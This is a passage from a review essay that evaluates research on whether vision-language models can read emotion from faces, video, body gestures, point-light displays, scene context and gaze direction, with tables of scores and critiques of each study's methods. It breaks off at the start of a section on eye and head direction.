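Even without the demand for 25 emotions, a written list doesn't show how close the model came to including an emotion it left out. Hallmen and colleagues show a portrait for which the open model Gemma-4-12B-it listed ten emotions but omitted elation, which three of the four experts had seen.

They replaced the list with 40 separate questions of the form "Does this face express anger?" Instead of waiting for a written answer, they read the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and calculated

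P(yes) = p("yes") / (p("yes") + p("no"))

Gemma's P(yes) for elation was 0.011 for the portrait above. Although low, this was higher than its P(yes) for elation for 84 per cent of the portraits. Gemma rarely gives elation a high probability, so 0.011 from this model is a sign that elation is present.

The team converted such values by rank to compare them with the experts' ratings. For example, if 80 per cent of the experts' ratings for elation are 0 and the next 5 per cent are 1, a portrait that ranks above 84 per cent of the others on P(yes) gets a 1. The researchers worked out this conversion on half of the portraits and applied it to the other half, so that no model was scored against the same ratings used to convert its values. They converted the ratings from written lists in the same way.

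They tested eleven open models with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. On the five reliable categories, the models averaged 0.425 when scored from written lists, below the 0.468 between two experts. When scored by P(yes), they averaged 0.553, and all eleven exceeded 0.468. This average was level with Schuhmann's specialised network, although nobody had trained the models on these portraits. Across all 40 categories, the models were also mostly below the experts when scored from lists and above them when scored by P(yes).

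A model can beat a single expert more easily than an average of several, because one person's ratings include personal quirks that disappear in an average. Hallmen and colleagues calculated a stricter reference by comparing the average of three experts with the fourth, which gave 0.563. Scored the same way, the models averaged 0.543. One model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, scored significantly above the three-expert average, and six scored significantly below it. This comparison is probably fairer, because a VLM has learned from descriptions by many people, so its judgements should resemble a panel's more than one person's.

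### Where the improvement comes from

With P(yes) scoring, the model considers one emotion at a time, and the researchers read a probability instead of a printed answer. To separate the effects of these two changes, Hallmen and colleagues asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 7 for each emotion on 500 of the portraits. They scored both the digit the model would print and the average of all eight digits weighted by their probabilities.

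| How the model answers | Average kappa, 500 portraits |
|---|---|
| One written list of emotions | 0.41 |
| One printed digit per emotion | 0.47 |
| One digit per emotion, averaged by probability | 0.52 |
| Probability of "yes" per emotion | 0.53 |

About half of the improvement comes from asking about one emotion at a time and about half from reading the model's probabilities. Asking for yes or no instead of a digit makes no significant difference. Anyone can get the first half by asking 40 questions, but the second requires access to the probabilities, which companies don't always provide. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (Frontera Del Valle, 2026) tested a Gemini model and GPT-4o in September 2026, and neither company's interface gave usable probabilities for the first word of an answer.

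The improvement may come from probabilities putting the portraits in a better order, such as from least to most angry, or only from their making finer distinctions than written ratings, in which most emotions get a 0. To separate the two, Hallmen and colleagues coarsened each model's P(yes) values until they had the same number of levels and ties as its written ratings. About 40 per cent of the improvement remained, so the order was better. But the average fell to 0.478, close to the agreement between two experts, and only six of the eleven models still scored above the experts.

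The advantage of P(yes) over written lists also depends heavily on the conversion by rank, and shrinks from 0.128 to 0.021 without it. Multiplying a probability of 0.011 by 7 and rounding gives 0, which discards the information that 0.011 is high for that model. Average precision, which ignores the rating scale and measures only whether a model ranks faces showing an emotion above the rest, rose from 0.561 to 0.773, so the conversion did not create the result. But the conversion requires a set of faces that experts have already rated. Someone who uploads a single photograph to a chatbot has no such set and will get an answer much closer to the written list.

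Other methods did not reach the same score. Averaging 16 written replies per portrait gave 0.424, no better than the score for lists above. Training on some 19,000 yes-or-no questions about faces made no significant difference to six of the eight models trained this way, which suggests that most of them could already do what the questions required.

Tests unrelated to emotion can go wrong in similar ways. Frontera Del Valle asked the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B where an object was in a photograph, with nine places to choose from. The model was right 68.5 per cent of the time when the options were phrases such as "top-left" and 20 per cent when they were pixel coordinates. Five times during that project, the scoring software marked a capable model as incapable. In one case, the model answered "Green" and the software accepted only "green".

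### Generated portraits and real photographs

The large improvement comes entirely from generated faces. These may suit VLMs unusually well, since image generators and VLMs both learn what an elated face should look like from captioned pictures. Hallmen and colleagues also tested real faces using FACES, which contains 2,052 photographs of 171 people posing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral expression. Choosing the expression with the highest P(yes) raised accuracy by an average of 3 percentage points compared with using the models' written answers. Six models improved significantly and two got worse. When the team removed the neutral faces, the method slightly lowered accuracy on average.

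FACES is a different task, however, because each photograph has one correct answer out of six. A method that distinguishes a faint smile from a broad one therefore has little chance to help. The result shows that P(yes) is not a general fix for poor accuracy, but not whether it would improve intensity ratings for real faces. Testing that would require photographs with individual ratings from several people.

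Hallmen and colleagues also didn't test any closed commercial models. The evidence on those comes from the Gemini control and the other published runs, all of which used models that are now more than a year old.

### Classifiers and VLMs on video

Video shows the face moving, which should make emotions easier to recognise. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on two collections of short clips, MAFW, which has 11 emotion categories, and DFEW, which has seven. A few common emotions dominate such collections, so the team built balanced test sets with 45 clips per category from MAFW and 100 per category from DFEW.

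They compared eight VLMs with MAE-DFER and HiCMAE, two specialised networks that only classify faces in video. The table gives F1 scores for some of these models, averaged over all the emotion categories. A model's F1 for an emotion is high only if it finds most of the clips that show that emotion and seldom applies the label to others. "Shuffled" means the team put the frames of each clip in random order.

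| Model | MAFW | MAFW, shuffled | DFEW | DFEW, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-DFER (classifier) | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| HiCMAE (classifier) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EmotionQwen | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The open VLMs, most of which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, score below the classifiers. But Gemini 2.5 Flash beat both classifiers on DFEW and scored between them on MAFW.

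The comparison also favours the classifiers, because Agarwal and colleagues had trained them on the remaining clips of the same collections. A classifier trained on MAFW, for example, has learned what MAFW's annotators call contempt. The VLMs had no such training and worked only from the instructions. The scores are therefore a fair guide to which tool to use on clips like these, but weaker evidence of how well a VLM can perceive emotion.

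### Rare emotions and the neutral answer

Agarwal and colleagues offer two explanations for the VLMs' low scores. One is that the models have seen too few examples of the rarer emotions. Companies don't publish their training data, so the team used the frequency of each emotion word in Google Books to approximate how often the emotion appears in that data. Across the 11 categories of MAFW, the correlation between a word's frequency in English books and the model's F1 score for that emotion was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL. With Chinese books, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.75.

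These correlations are strong but imprecise, because they rest on only eleven points. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.80 among eleven points is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.95. The correlations could also arise because some emotions are easier to see than others. Happiness is a common word, but it also has an obvious sign in the smile, whereas helplessness is a rarer word for a state with no agreed facial expression. The classifiers, which learn from clips and never process the words, show much the same pattern. HiCMAE scored 0.69 on happiness and 0.04 on helplessness. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of helplessness in its training clips, but helplessness may just be hard to see. Comparing the models' scores with how well people recognise each emotion would help separate the two explanations.

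Their stronger evidence is the direction of the errors. Qwen2.5-VL called 26 of the 45 contemptuous clips neutral but only one of the 45 neutral clips contemptuous. If it confused the two expressions only because they look alike, it should make the mistake about equally often in both directions. It also labelled disappointed and helpless clips neutral to the same extent, and it called 12 disappointed clips sad but only two sad clips disappointed. By contrast, it confused anger and disgust about equally in both directions. The researchers conclude that the model falls back on common emotions when it is unsure.

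The full table of errors suggests that Qwen2.5-VL overuses "neutral" for common emotions as well as rare ones. It gave that answer for 190 of the 495 clips, when only 45 were neutral. Happiness is one of the common emotions, yet the model called 18 of the 45 happy clips neutral and only one neutral clip happy. Overusing one answer this much will produce lopsided errors with almost every other emotion. The model may be treating any faint expression as no expression.

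As a remedy, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on about 1,500 clips, with equal numbers for each emotion. Its F1 score on MAFW rose from 0.24 to 0.32, still below both classifiers. Its score for helplessness rose from 0 to 0.28, while its score for disappointment fell slightly. Judging by the published precision and recall, the model answered "helplessness" twice before the training and about 117 times after it, and four out of five of those later answers were wrong. The training evidently made the model use rare labels more often, but it is less clear that it taught the model to recognise those emotions.

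### Shuffled frames and brief expressions

Agarwal and colleagues' other explanation is that VLMs make little use of temporal information. When the team shuffled the frames, both classifiers lost about 15 per cent of their score. The VLMs' scores hardly changed, and Qwen2.5-VL improved slightly on MAFW. The researchers conclude that VLMs treat a video as a "bag of frames", an unordered collection of stills.

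The classifiers' drop in performance on shuffled clips may exaggerate how much frame order matters. They were trained on smooth movement, so the jerkiness of a shuffled clip could cause errors even if the order carried little information about the emotion. The VLMs received about one frame per second in the standard set-up. Frames that far apart miss most of a face's movement, so there may have been little order left for shuffling to destroy.

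The low frame rate can also make models miss microexpressions, the involuntary expressions that some psychologists regard as especially revealing. These last between 0.25 and 0.5 seconds, so at one frame per second, a model has only a 25 to 50 per cent chance of getting a frame that contains a given microexpression. At five frames per second, the frames are 0.2 seconds apart, so every microexpression appears in at least one.

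Qwen2.5-VL and EmotionQwen scored higher on MAFW with five frames per second than with one, but their scores fell as the frame rate rose further, eventually dropping below their scores at one frame per second. Agarwal and colleagues think that the many nearly identical image tokens dilute the models' attention.

One remedy is to convert some of the frames into text. The VLM first processes four frames from each gap between the regular stills and writes a short description of how the face moves. It then receives the stills and descriptions in chronological order and names the emotion. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 0.24 to 0.27 on MAFW and from 0.46 to 0.48 on DFEW. Two other models improved by one to three points.

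These gains don't establish that the missing information was in the skipped frames, though Agarwal and colleagues call them "diagnostically conclusive". The method uses five frames per second, one regular still and four extra frames, and the models had already done best at that rate. The published gains are measured against one frame per second, so they don't show whether the descriptions add anything to the extra frames. The team also didn't check how many of the clips contain a microexpression.

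Drawing on the frames to direct the models' attention lowered Qwen2.5-VL's F1 score, whether the marks were red circles round the face, heat maps or arrows for movement. This may be because such marks are rare in the pictures that VLMs learn from.

### Whether the readout could explain the video results

The VLMs in the video study chose one emotion from a list, so they never had to invent 25. Simple errors in extracting the answers are unlikely to matter much. In Frontera Del Valle's multiple-choice tests, the written answer and the most probable first token agreed on 97 to 100 per cent of trials. On FACES, also a multiple-choice test, P(yes) made little difference. This suggests that we can't assume the flaw in EmoNet-Face-HQ also applies to video.

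The excess of "neutral" answers may arise because the model has to choose the single most probable label. If a model always gives contempt a low probability, it will never choose contempt, even on clips where that probability is ten times higher than usual. Gemma's 0.011 for elation was such a case, and conversion by rank recovered it. The FACES test didn't use that conversion, so its result doesn't show whether the conversion would help here. Comparing each emotion's probability with the same model's values on other clips might recover much of what Qwen2.5-VL seems to miss.

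A newer video test, *Chehre* (Azari, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), produced similar errors. The researchers filmed students acting out 40 emojis and transferred their facial movements to synthetic faces. About 30 people judged each of the 2,111 clips. The models chose from up to six words and "None". On about 43 per cent of the clips, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more recent GPT-5.6-Terra picked the word that people rated highest. The viewers agreed so little that a single person would often have missed the top word too. On 29 to 60 per cent of the clips, the open models included "None" in their answers even though people clearly saw an expression. The figure was 18 per cent for GPT-5.6-Terra and 3 per cent for Gemini.

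Azari and colleagues also found that scores on video depend on how answers are collected. They had the models rate every word from 0 to 3, either once or 25 times with the ratings averaged. On the 300 most ambiguous clips, averaging raised GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy from 33 to 40 per cent and Gemini's from 27 to 39. When the 25 prompts each described a viewer with a different personality, GPT-5.6-Terra reached 44 per cent. On the 300 clearest clips, averaging did not improve accuracy. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties, since a single set of 0-to-3 ratings often leaves two words tied. That would match the finding on still portraits that finer distinctions account for more than half of the improvement.

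Changing the prompt can matter as much as averaging. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual and Textual Prompts in VLLMs for Enhancing Emotion Recognition*, asked older models about the setting, the body language, the other people and the facial muscles before asking for the emotion. They also marked the faces with numbered boxes and labels for muscle movements. Accuracy on DFEW rose from 31.4 to 42.3 per cent for Qwen2-VL and from 40.8 to 46.5 per cent for LLaVA-NeXT, without additional training. But separate face-analysis software detected the muscle movements and selected which ones to show based on the emotion it predicted, so some of the improvement may come from that software.

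The shuffled-frame result is the hardest to explain by answer format. The VLMs answered in the same format whether or not the frames were in order, so a poor format would have lowered both scores. It could still have hidden a small effect, because a model's probabilities can shift without changing its top label. Neither team has asked Hallmen's yes-or-no questions about clips at five frames per second, both in order and shuffled, a test that would show whether the probabilities depend on frame order at all.

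## Emotion from gesture and posture

Most of the tests so far showed little below the neck. People also read emotion from the body, and when an emotion is very intense they may learn more from the body than from the face. Aviezer, Trope and Todorov (2012), in *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions*, showed volunteers photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost a point. Volunteers who saw only the faces could not tell the winners from the losers, but those who saw only the bodies or the whole player could. When the researchers put a winner's face on a loser's body, or the reverse, people's judgements followed the body. The press photograph of Serena Williams, whose triumphant face looks distressed when the rest of her body is cropped out, fits this finding.

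A VLM that relied only on faces would therefore probably misjudge some of the strongest emotions. To test whether a model can infer emotion from the body, a tester has to hide the face.

### Gemini on gestures filmed from the neck down

*Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) used clips from the EU-Emotion Stimulus Set, in which professional actors performed emotions against a plain background. The clips show the actors from the neck down, so their faces aren't visible. For some emotions that involve another person, such as jealousy, two actors performed together.

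The team chose 36 clips, two for each of 18 emotions. In earlier research, between 40 and 95 per cent of people had recognised the emotion in each clip. In February and March 2025, the team gave each clip 20 times to three of Google's Gemini models. The models chose from six answers: the correct emotion, four other emotions and "none of the above". Random guessing would be correct about 17 per cent of the time. The human scores come from the clips' original validation study, published in 2016, in which people chose from the same six answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

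| | All 36 clips | 14 positive clips | 20 negative clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77.1 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| Gemini Pro 2 (experimental) | 71.4 | 85.4 | 58.8 |
| Gemini Flash 2 | 64.7 | 79.6 | 50.8 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 60.1 | 64.3 | 53.3 |

The other two clips were neutral, and the published averages imply that all three models got them right every time.

All the models did worse than people overall, but by less than the paper's effect sizes suggest. The paper reports Cohen's h, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions, as 0.25 to 0.72, but its own percentages give 0.13 to 0.37. The split between pleasant and unpleasant emotions is more striking. People recognised positive and negative gestures about equally well, while Pro 2 did 9 points better than people on the positive ones and 18 points worse on the negative ones.

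The models' successes are probably not due to memorised answers, because researchers have to request the clips from the dataset's developers. When Piterman and colleagues described the dataset to the models, none of the models' responses showed specific knowledge of it.

### Mistakes on negative gestures

Piterman and colleagues call the gap between positive and negative gestures a positivity bias. They warn that a therapy tool with this bias could overlook a patient's despair or anxiety. In most of the errors they describe, the models mistook one unpleasant emotion for another, although the term suggests that they mistake unhappy people for happy ones. The models read "afraid" as "ashamed" in 38 to 55 per cent of trials, and "sad" as "disgusted" in 30 to 100 per cent. Flash 2 and Pro 1.5 also often read "angry" as "disgusted".

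The clips of someone feeling hurt, which no model ever recognised, are a partial exception. Pro 2 and Flash 2 answered "surprised" or "unfriendly", and Pro 1.5 answered "happy" or "unfriendly". The team's warning is about errors like "happy". A tool that mistook sadness for disgust could also harm a patient, but it would at least show that something was wrong.

Piterman and colleagues think the main cause is probably training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and tend to reward agreeable ones. They cite the larger gap in the two newer models, which they believe had more of this training. But "disgusted" is no more agreeable than "sad", so a habit of pleasing users would not explain most of the confusions. The models may instead be poor at telling negative gestures apart. The researchers propose comparing models before and after this training to measure how much it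 contributes.

The valence gap is also based on few clips. The statistical tests treat a model's 720 answers as independent, but a model often gives the same answer all 20 times it is shown a clip. Pro 2's scores are roughly what it would get by recognising 12 of the 14 positive clips and 12 of the 20 negative ones. If each clip counted only once, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The other two models showed a gap in the same direction, but they are closely related to Pro 2 and were tested on the same clips.

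The team predicted the valence gap in advance. It ran a first round of tests, registered its hypotheses publicly, and only then analysed a new set of answers. This makes it unlikely that the team picked out the gap after seeing the main results. Three of its other predictions failed: the models did not match people on gestures, the more advanced models did not do significantly better than the less advanced one, and all three models recognised emotions better from gestures than from tone of voice, although the team had predicted the opposite. The valence gap might not appear with other clips, or in models newer than those of early 2025.

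### Gestures that mean nothing

The actors in these clips moved to express something, but in ordinary life people also scratch their heads and fold their arms for reasons unrelated to their feelings. *Mind the Motions* (Lee, Jeong et al., 2025) includes such movements in a benchmark of four-second clips from films, sitcoms and reality programmes. For each clip, annotators picked out a gesture and chose its meaning from a body-language dictionary by the former FBI agent Joe Navarro, or marked it as having no particular meaning. The models had to identify what the gesture meant.

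On gestures that had a meaning, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.3 per cent for people without training in psychology and 76.3 per cent for psychologists. On gestures without a meaning, GPT-4o fell to 49.4 per cent, while untrained people rose to 73.3 per cent and psychologists to 86.3 per cent. The smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL never recognised that a gesture was meaningless. The models' disadvantage against untrained people therefore comes from treating meaningless movements as meaningful. If a stranger crosses their arms because they are cold, a user who asks a chatbot what the gesture means could easily get a confident but wrong answer.

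Lee and colleagues also conclude that models are bad at spotting gestures. When asked whether a named gesture appeared in a clip, people were right about 90 per cent of the time and GPT-4o only 45. But InternVL3-2B, a much smaller model, scored 95.6. When the models had to pick the right gesture out of four, they all scored between 59 and 68 per cent, and InternVL3-2B was only 3 points ahead of GPT-4o. The yes-or-no scores vary much more, so they probably reflect how readily each model answers "appears", a readout problem like those in the tests of facial emotion.

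The dictionary is a weak standard as well. It lists feeling insecure or threatened as a meaning of crossed arms, and a model that gives the same meaning has learned a common belief about body language, which may be false. The models also received up to a minute of dialogue when they explained a gesture, so some of their correct answers may have come from the words.

### Photographs with the face covered

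In *Anatomy of a Feeling*, Saim, Duong and colleagues (2025) ran face-detection software on ordinary photographs and covered each detected face with a block of colour. They asked three models to choose one of the six basic emotions or "neutral" for both the original and the covered versions.

They used two prompts. The plain one asked only for the emotion. The detailed one explained that bodies can express emotion, and asked the model to name the emotion and describe the visible body parts, the likely inner sensations and the scene. For covered photographs, both prompts also told the model to ignore the covered area. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for two collections of everyday photographs, HECO and EMOTIC.

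| Model and collection | Plain prompt, face visible | Plain prompt, face covered | Detailed prompt, face visible | Detailed prompt, face covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HECO | 30.6 | 16.9 | 34.5 | 31.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B, HECO | 30.6 | 14.3 | 30.1 | 23.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, HECO | 26.2 | 14.4 | 29.5 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EMOTIC | 28.6 | 15.6 | 27.7 | 26.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, EMOTIC | 26.5 | 17.2 | 28.0 | 24.8 |
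| Llama-3.2-11B, EMOTIC | 23.3 | 17.1 | 21.5 | 20.7 |

When the face was covered, the models lost between a quarter and a half of their score with the plain prompt and answered "neutral" more often. With the detailed prompt they lost much less, and Gemini lost hardly anything. The rest of the picture evidently contained enough information for Gemini to score nearly as well, but it made little use of that information until prompted to.

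Saim and colleagues attribute the drop to a failure of attention. They asked Llama-3.2-11B, "What is the emotion displayed in the image?", and mapped how much weight its middle layers gave to each part of the photograph. When the face was visible, the weight was concentrated on it, especially around the mouth. When a block of colour covered the face, the weight either stayed on the block or moved away from it, but the arms, hands and torso got no more than before.

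This finding is narrower than the paper's conclusion that VLMs in general fail to redirect their attention. The maps come from one fairly small model and one bare question, so they don't show what happens under the detailed prompt, where the scores recovered. With that prompt, covering the face in HECO photographs did change the models' descriptions. The limbs' share of body-part mentions rose from 17 to 50 per cent, and the share for the head and face fell from 41 to 5 per cent. This is weak evidence about attention, though, because the prompt had told the models to ignore the covered area.

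The study also has no human scores for the covered photographs, so it is unclear how much of the drop counts as a failure. Some of the pictures show little besides a face, so "neutral" may be a reasonable answer once they are covered. People find some bodily expressions hard to read even when they can see the whole body. In a trial for *Do Bodily Expressions Compete with Facial Expressions?*, 25 people chose from six emotions to label photographs of actors' bodily expressions. They were right about 74 per cent of the time for fear and 73 for happiness, but 58 for anger and 50 for disgust.

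Covering the face leaves the surroundings in view, so the models could have recovered by using the scene rather than the body. Saim and colleagues noticed that descriptions of covered photographs contained more detail about the surroundings. They also tested a third collection, BESST, made up of laboratory photographs of people posing emotions with their faces masked. The detailed prompt raised Gemini's score by 14.6 points on the covered HECO photographs, but only from 51.9 to 52.7 on BESST, where there is no scene to help. Much of Gemini's recovery on HECO may therefore have come from the scene. Llama gained 15.6 points on BESST, so the prompt seems to have helped that model use information from the body.

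*Face Is Not All You Need* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests models with some of the evidence missing, gives a more favourable picture of how they cope without a clear face. The face was the main source of information, but body language and scene kept accuracy from collapsing when the face was degraded. The benchmark's method has a model describe the face, body, scene and sound separately before it names the emotion. This resembles Saim's detailed prompt, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that models neglect the body when the question is short.

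Composite pictures like those in the tennis experiment would show more directly which cue a model follows. Psychologists already have suitable ones. *Perception of emotionally incongruent cues*, a study of people with Parkinson's disease, combined sad, angry, fearful and happy faces with bodies from BESST that showed the same four emotions, producing 8 matching and 24 mismatched figures. Participants also saw each face and body alone. If a model could name the emotions in a mismatched figure's face and body when shown each separately, its answer for the whole figure would show which one it followed.

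### Bodies reduced to moving dots

In a photograph of a footballer with raised arms and a covered face, the goal and the cheering crowd still show that he is celebrating, so a model could answer correctly without registering the position of his arms. Clips of actors against a plain background remove those cues, but they still show clothing, hands and any props.

Point-light displays show a person only as about a dozen bright dots on a dark background, one for each of the main joints. A still display shows posture, and a moving one adds how the joints move. People can usually recognise a human figure within moments, and can often tell what the person is doing or feeling. However, a clenched fist and an open hand look the same when the wrist is a single dot.

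For *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) made point-light displays from recordings of real movement. In 158 clips, one person performed an action such as dancing, laughing or sweeping a floor, and in another 70, two people interacted. Six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, chose the action or the intention behind it from three options. Two people who took the test got about 93 per cent right.

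On clips of one person, the models scored between 29 and 46 per cent, while guessing would average 33. With 158 clips, a model that guessed would usually score between 26 and 41 per cent, and nine of the twelve published scores fall in that range. Clips of two people were no easier on average, although Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the intentions in them 48 per cent of the time. The models did best on one person pulling another up (83 per cent) and two people holding hands (75 per cent), but each figure appears to come from a single clip.

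The models received only eight consecutive frames from the middle of each clip, at 128 by 128 pixels, so they had much less information than a person who watches the whole clip. At 30 frames a second, eight frames last about a quarter of a second, which may not be enough to tell mopping from sweeping. Gemini received the eight frames combined into a single image. If the model's answer was uninformative, the researchers tried slightly earlier or later frames, up to three times. The low scores are therefore good evidence that these models could not identify actions from a brief sequence of dots, but they don't show how the models would do with the full movement.

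*Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler demonstration, using a single still figure made of dots, with its arms and legs spread. An early Gemini 2.0 model mistook the dots for a constellation, while later versions recognised a human body. When the researchers rotated the picture by 20 degrees, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed to recognise the figure properly. As with GPT-4o and the inverted eyes, recognition seems to depend on seeing a figure the usual way up. Failing at such a small tilt matters for reading posture, because people lean, slump and bend much further than that. But one picture can't show how often models fail this way.

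Neither of these studies tested emotion. Kadambi and colleagues asked about actions and intentions, which researchers also study with moving shapes that have no body. *Difficulties in Recognising Dynamic but not Static Emotional Body Movements*, a psychology study, used fearful, happy and neutral movements in three forms: still photographs with blurred faces, ordinary clips and point-light clips, with 24 of each. A model that recognised fear in the ordinary clips but not in the point-light clips would probably be relying on something other than joint movement.

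### Body and scene in the EMOTIC photographs

Point-light displays isolate the body, so they can't show how much it contributes when everything else is visible. Researchers have mostly studied that with EMOTIC, one of the collections in the face-covering experiment. *Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset* (Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) describes 23,571 photographs of people in everyday situations, with labels for 34,320 of the people. Annotators gave each person one or more of 26 categories, such as engagement, affection, fatigue and embarrassment. More than a quarter of the people have a partly hidden or very blurred face.

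EMOTIC's labels record perceived emotion, and annotators agreed only modestly (average kappa about 0.3). The annotators saw the whole photograph, so their labels also reflect what they inferred from the scene. A model that answered "excitement" for every ski slope would often match these labels. EMOTIC is therefore a poor test of whether a model weighs a person's expression sensibly against the situation.

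Kosti and colleagues trained one network on a crop of the person, which usually included the face, and another on both the crop and the full picture. They scored the networks by average precision, a measure of ranking. The best score averaged over all categories was 23.9 with the crop alone and 27.4 with the full picture added.

The size of this gain depends on the formula used to measure a network's errors during training. The team trained each network with two. Adding the scene raised the average from 23.9 to 24.9 with the first formula and from 22.4 to 27.4 with the second. The gains for sadness and suffering also varied with the formula. The score for sadness rose from 8.1 to 10.4 with the first and from 6.2 to 19.7 with the second. The scene clearly helped these networks, but the experiment doesn't establish by how much.

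By 2024, general-purpose models could do better than the original network without any training on EMOTIC. *Contextual Emotion Recognition using Large Vision Language Models* (Etesam, Yalçın and colleagues, 2024) reported an F1 score of 34.5 for GPT-4 Vision and 28.8 for the original network. To reach 34.5, GPT-4 Vision needed a prompt that defined the 26 categories and asked for six of them. With a simpler prompt, it scored 26.1.

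To estimate what each kind of information contributes, Etesam and colleagues turned 1,000 photographs into short captions and had GPT-4 infer the emotions from the text alone. Each caption gave the person's age and sex, the action, the place and any physical signals, such as raised hands. The full captions scored 29.7. Leaving out the action lowered the score by 6 points, the place by 2.4, and the physical signals by only 0.2, which is well within the margin of error.

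Posture may still matter, because the physical signals in the captions were often wrong. CLIP, an older model that matches pictures to phrases, had chosen them from a list of 889. It described a girl grooming a dog as gripping her own throat, and a man shaking hands as putting his hands in his pockets. Removing such errors doesn't hurt performance. Some of the actions, such as crying and sleeping, also describe what the body is doing. Better captions did help on a separate set of 387 photographs of negative emotions. GPT-4 scored 26.2 there from automatic captions and 34.2 from human-written ones, close to GPT-4 Vision's 35.8 from the pictures themselves.

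More recently, *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context* (Abbas, Umair and Hameed, 2026) tested a network that combines a small image classifier for the crop of the person with CLIP for the whole scene. Its mean average precision was 34.5, up from 27.4 for the original network. The score matches GPT-4 Vision's only by coincidence, because average precision and F1 are different measures. Abbas and colleagues also tried two methods of stopping the network from relying too heavily on the setting (for instance, labelling people as sad because they are in a hospital). Neither improved the score. The annotators had seen the settings too, so a network that relies on the setting may match their labels better.

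Abbas and colleagues didn't test the crop of the person or the scene alone, so their results don't show how much each contributed. They upgraded the scene half of the network much more than the person half, which suggests that the scene accounts for most of the improvement. Compared with the best version of the original network, the score for happiness rose from 58 to 80, but surprise fell from 19 to 10 and fear from 14 to 10. The new network's scores of 89 for engagement and 10 for fear partly reflect how often annotators chose those words, because even a network that ranked people at random would score high on a common label and low on a rare one.

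## Following a person's gaze

A frightened face shows that something is wrong, and the person's gaze can show what they are frightened of. Gaze also helps people predict what someone will do next. *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants* describes an experiment in which an actor looked at one of two objects before grasping it. Infants aged 12 and 14 months, but not 8 months, recognised that the actor would probably grasp the object she had looked at.

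Where someone is looking and what they perceive there are different things. Mayrand, Capozzi and Ristic (2024), in *Gaze communicates both cue direction and agent mental states*, separated the two experimentally and found that people performed worse on their task when they did not match. Desires and intentions are distinct from both. A diner may stare at a cake because she wants a slice or because there is a fly on it. But a model that can't tell she is looking at the cake can't use her gaze as evidence for either explanation.

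### Which object is the person looking at?

For *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) took 900 photographs of two actors, each sitting alone at a table and looking at one of two to four objects. They asked 111 VLMs which object the person was looking at and listed the objects as options. Each model saw every photograph once, and 65 people judged 45 photographs each. Random guessing would be right about 42 per cent of the time across all the photographs.

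People were right 91 per cent of the time. Of the 111 models, 94 did not do significantly better than guessing, which with 900 photographs means scoring below about 45 per cent. *Can Vision Language Models Follow Human Gaze?* (2025), the team's first short report, counted 91 such models, probably because it excluded unreadable answers that the longer paper marked as wrong. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted its accuracy.

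The models' pooled answers were spread almost evenly over the options, with a slight preference for certain objects, such as a doll. When people made a mistake, they tended to choose the object next to the right one. This contrast suggests that people were estimating the direction of the gaze, while most of the models were guessing.

### Telling guessing from a crude strategy

Some models beat chance, but even the best were right only about half the time. A model could get such a score by guessing except in the few pictures where it happened to recognize the answer, or by applying one crude method to every picture. To distinguish between these possibilities, Zhang and colleagues used photographs that varied in difficulty according to the number of objects, the distance between them, and whether the camera faced the actor or was off to one side. They then showed each photograph ten more times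 to five of the best models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Adding objects makes guessing harder too, so the team compared each model's odds of being right with the odds of a guesser. With n objects, a guesser's odds are 1 to n − 1, and the comparison comes to

advantage = (n − 1) × accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

The advantage is the odds of a correct answer divided by the odds from guessing, so guessing scores 1 however many objects there are. On a later set of photographs, GPT-4o was right 65, 41 and 30 per cent of the time with two, three and four objects, which gives advantages of 1.9, 1.4 and 1.3. People were right 94, 88 and 76 per cent of the time on the original photographs, which gives advantages of 15.7, 14.7 and 9.5.

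All five models lost some of their advantage over chance as the number of objects grew, and all but Qwen2.5-VL also lost some when the objects were closer together. Moving objects closer together wouldn't affect guessing, and it shouldn't much affect a model that merely recalls similar pictures, since the scene looks nearly the same. The models must therefore have been using some information about direction, but not very precisely.

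People did worse on photographs taken from the side, where the eyes are harder to see. Zhang and colleagues found no such drop in the models, although the sample was too small to rule one out. They suggested that the models judged direction from the head, which is easy to see from any side, and ignored the eyes. The head gives only a rough direction, so this strategy would fail when objects are close together.

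### Turning the eyes but not the head

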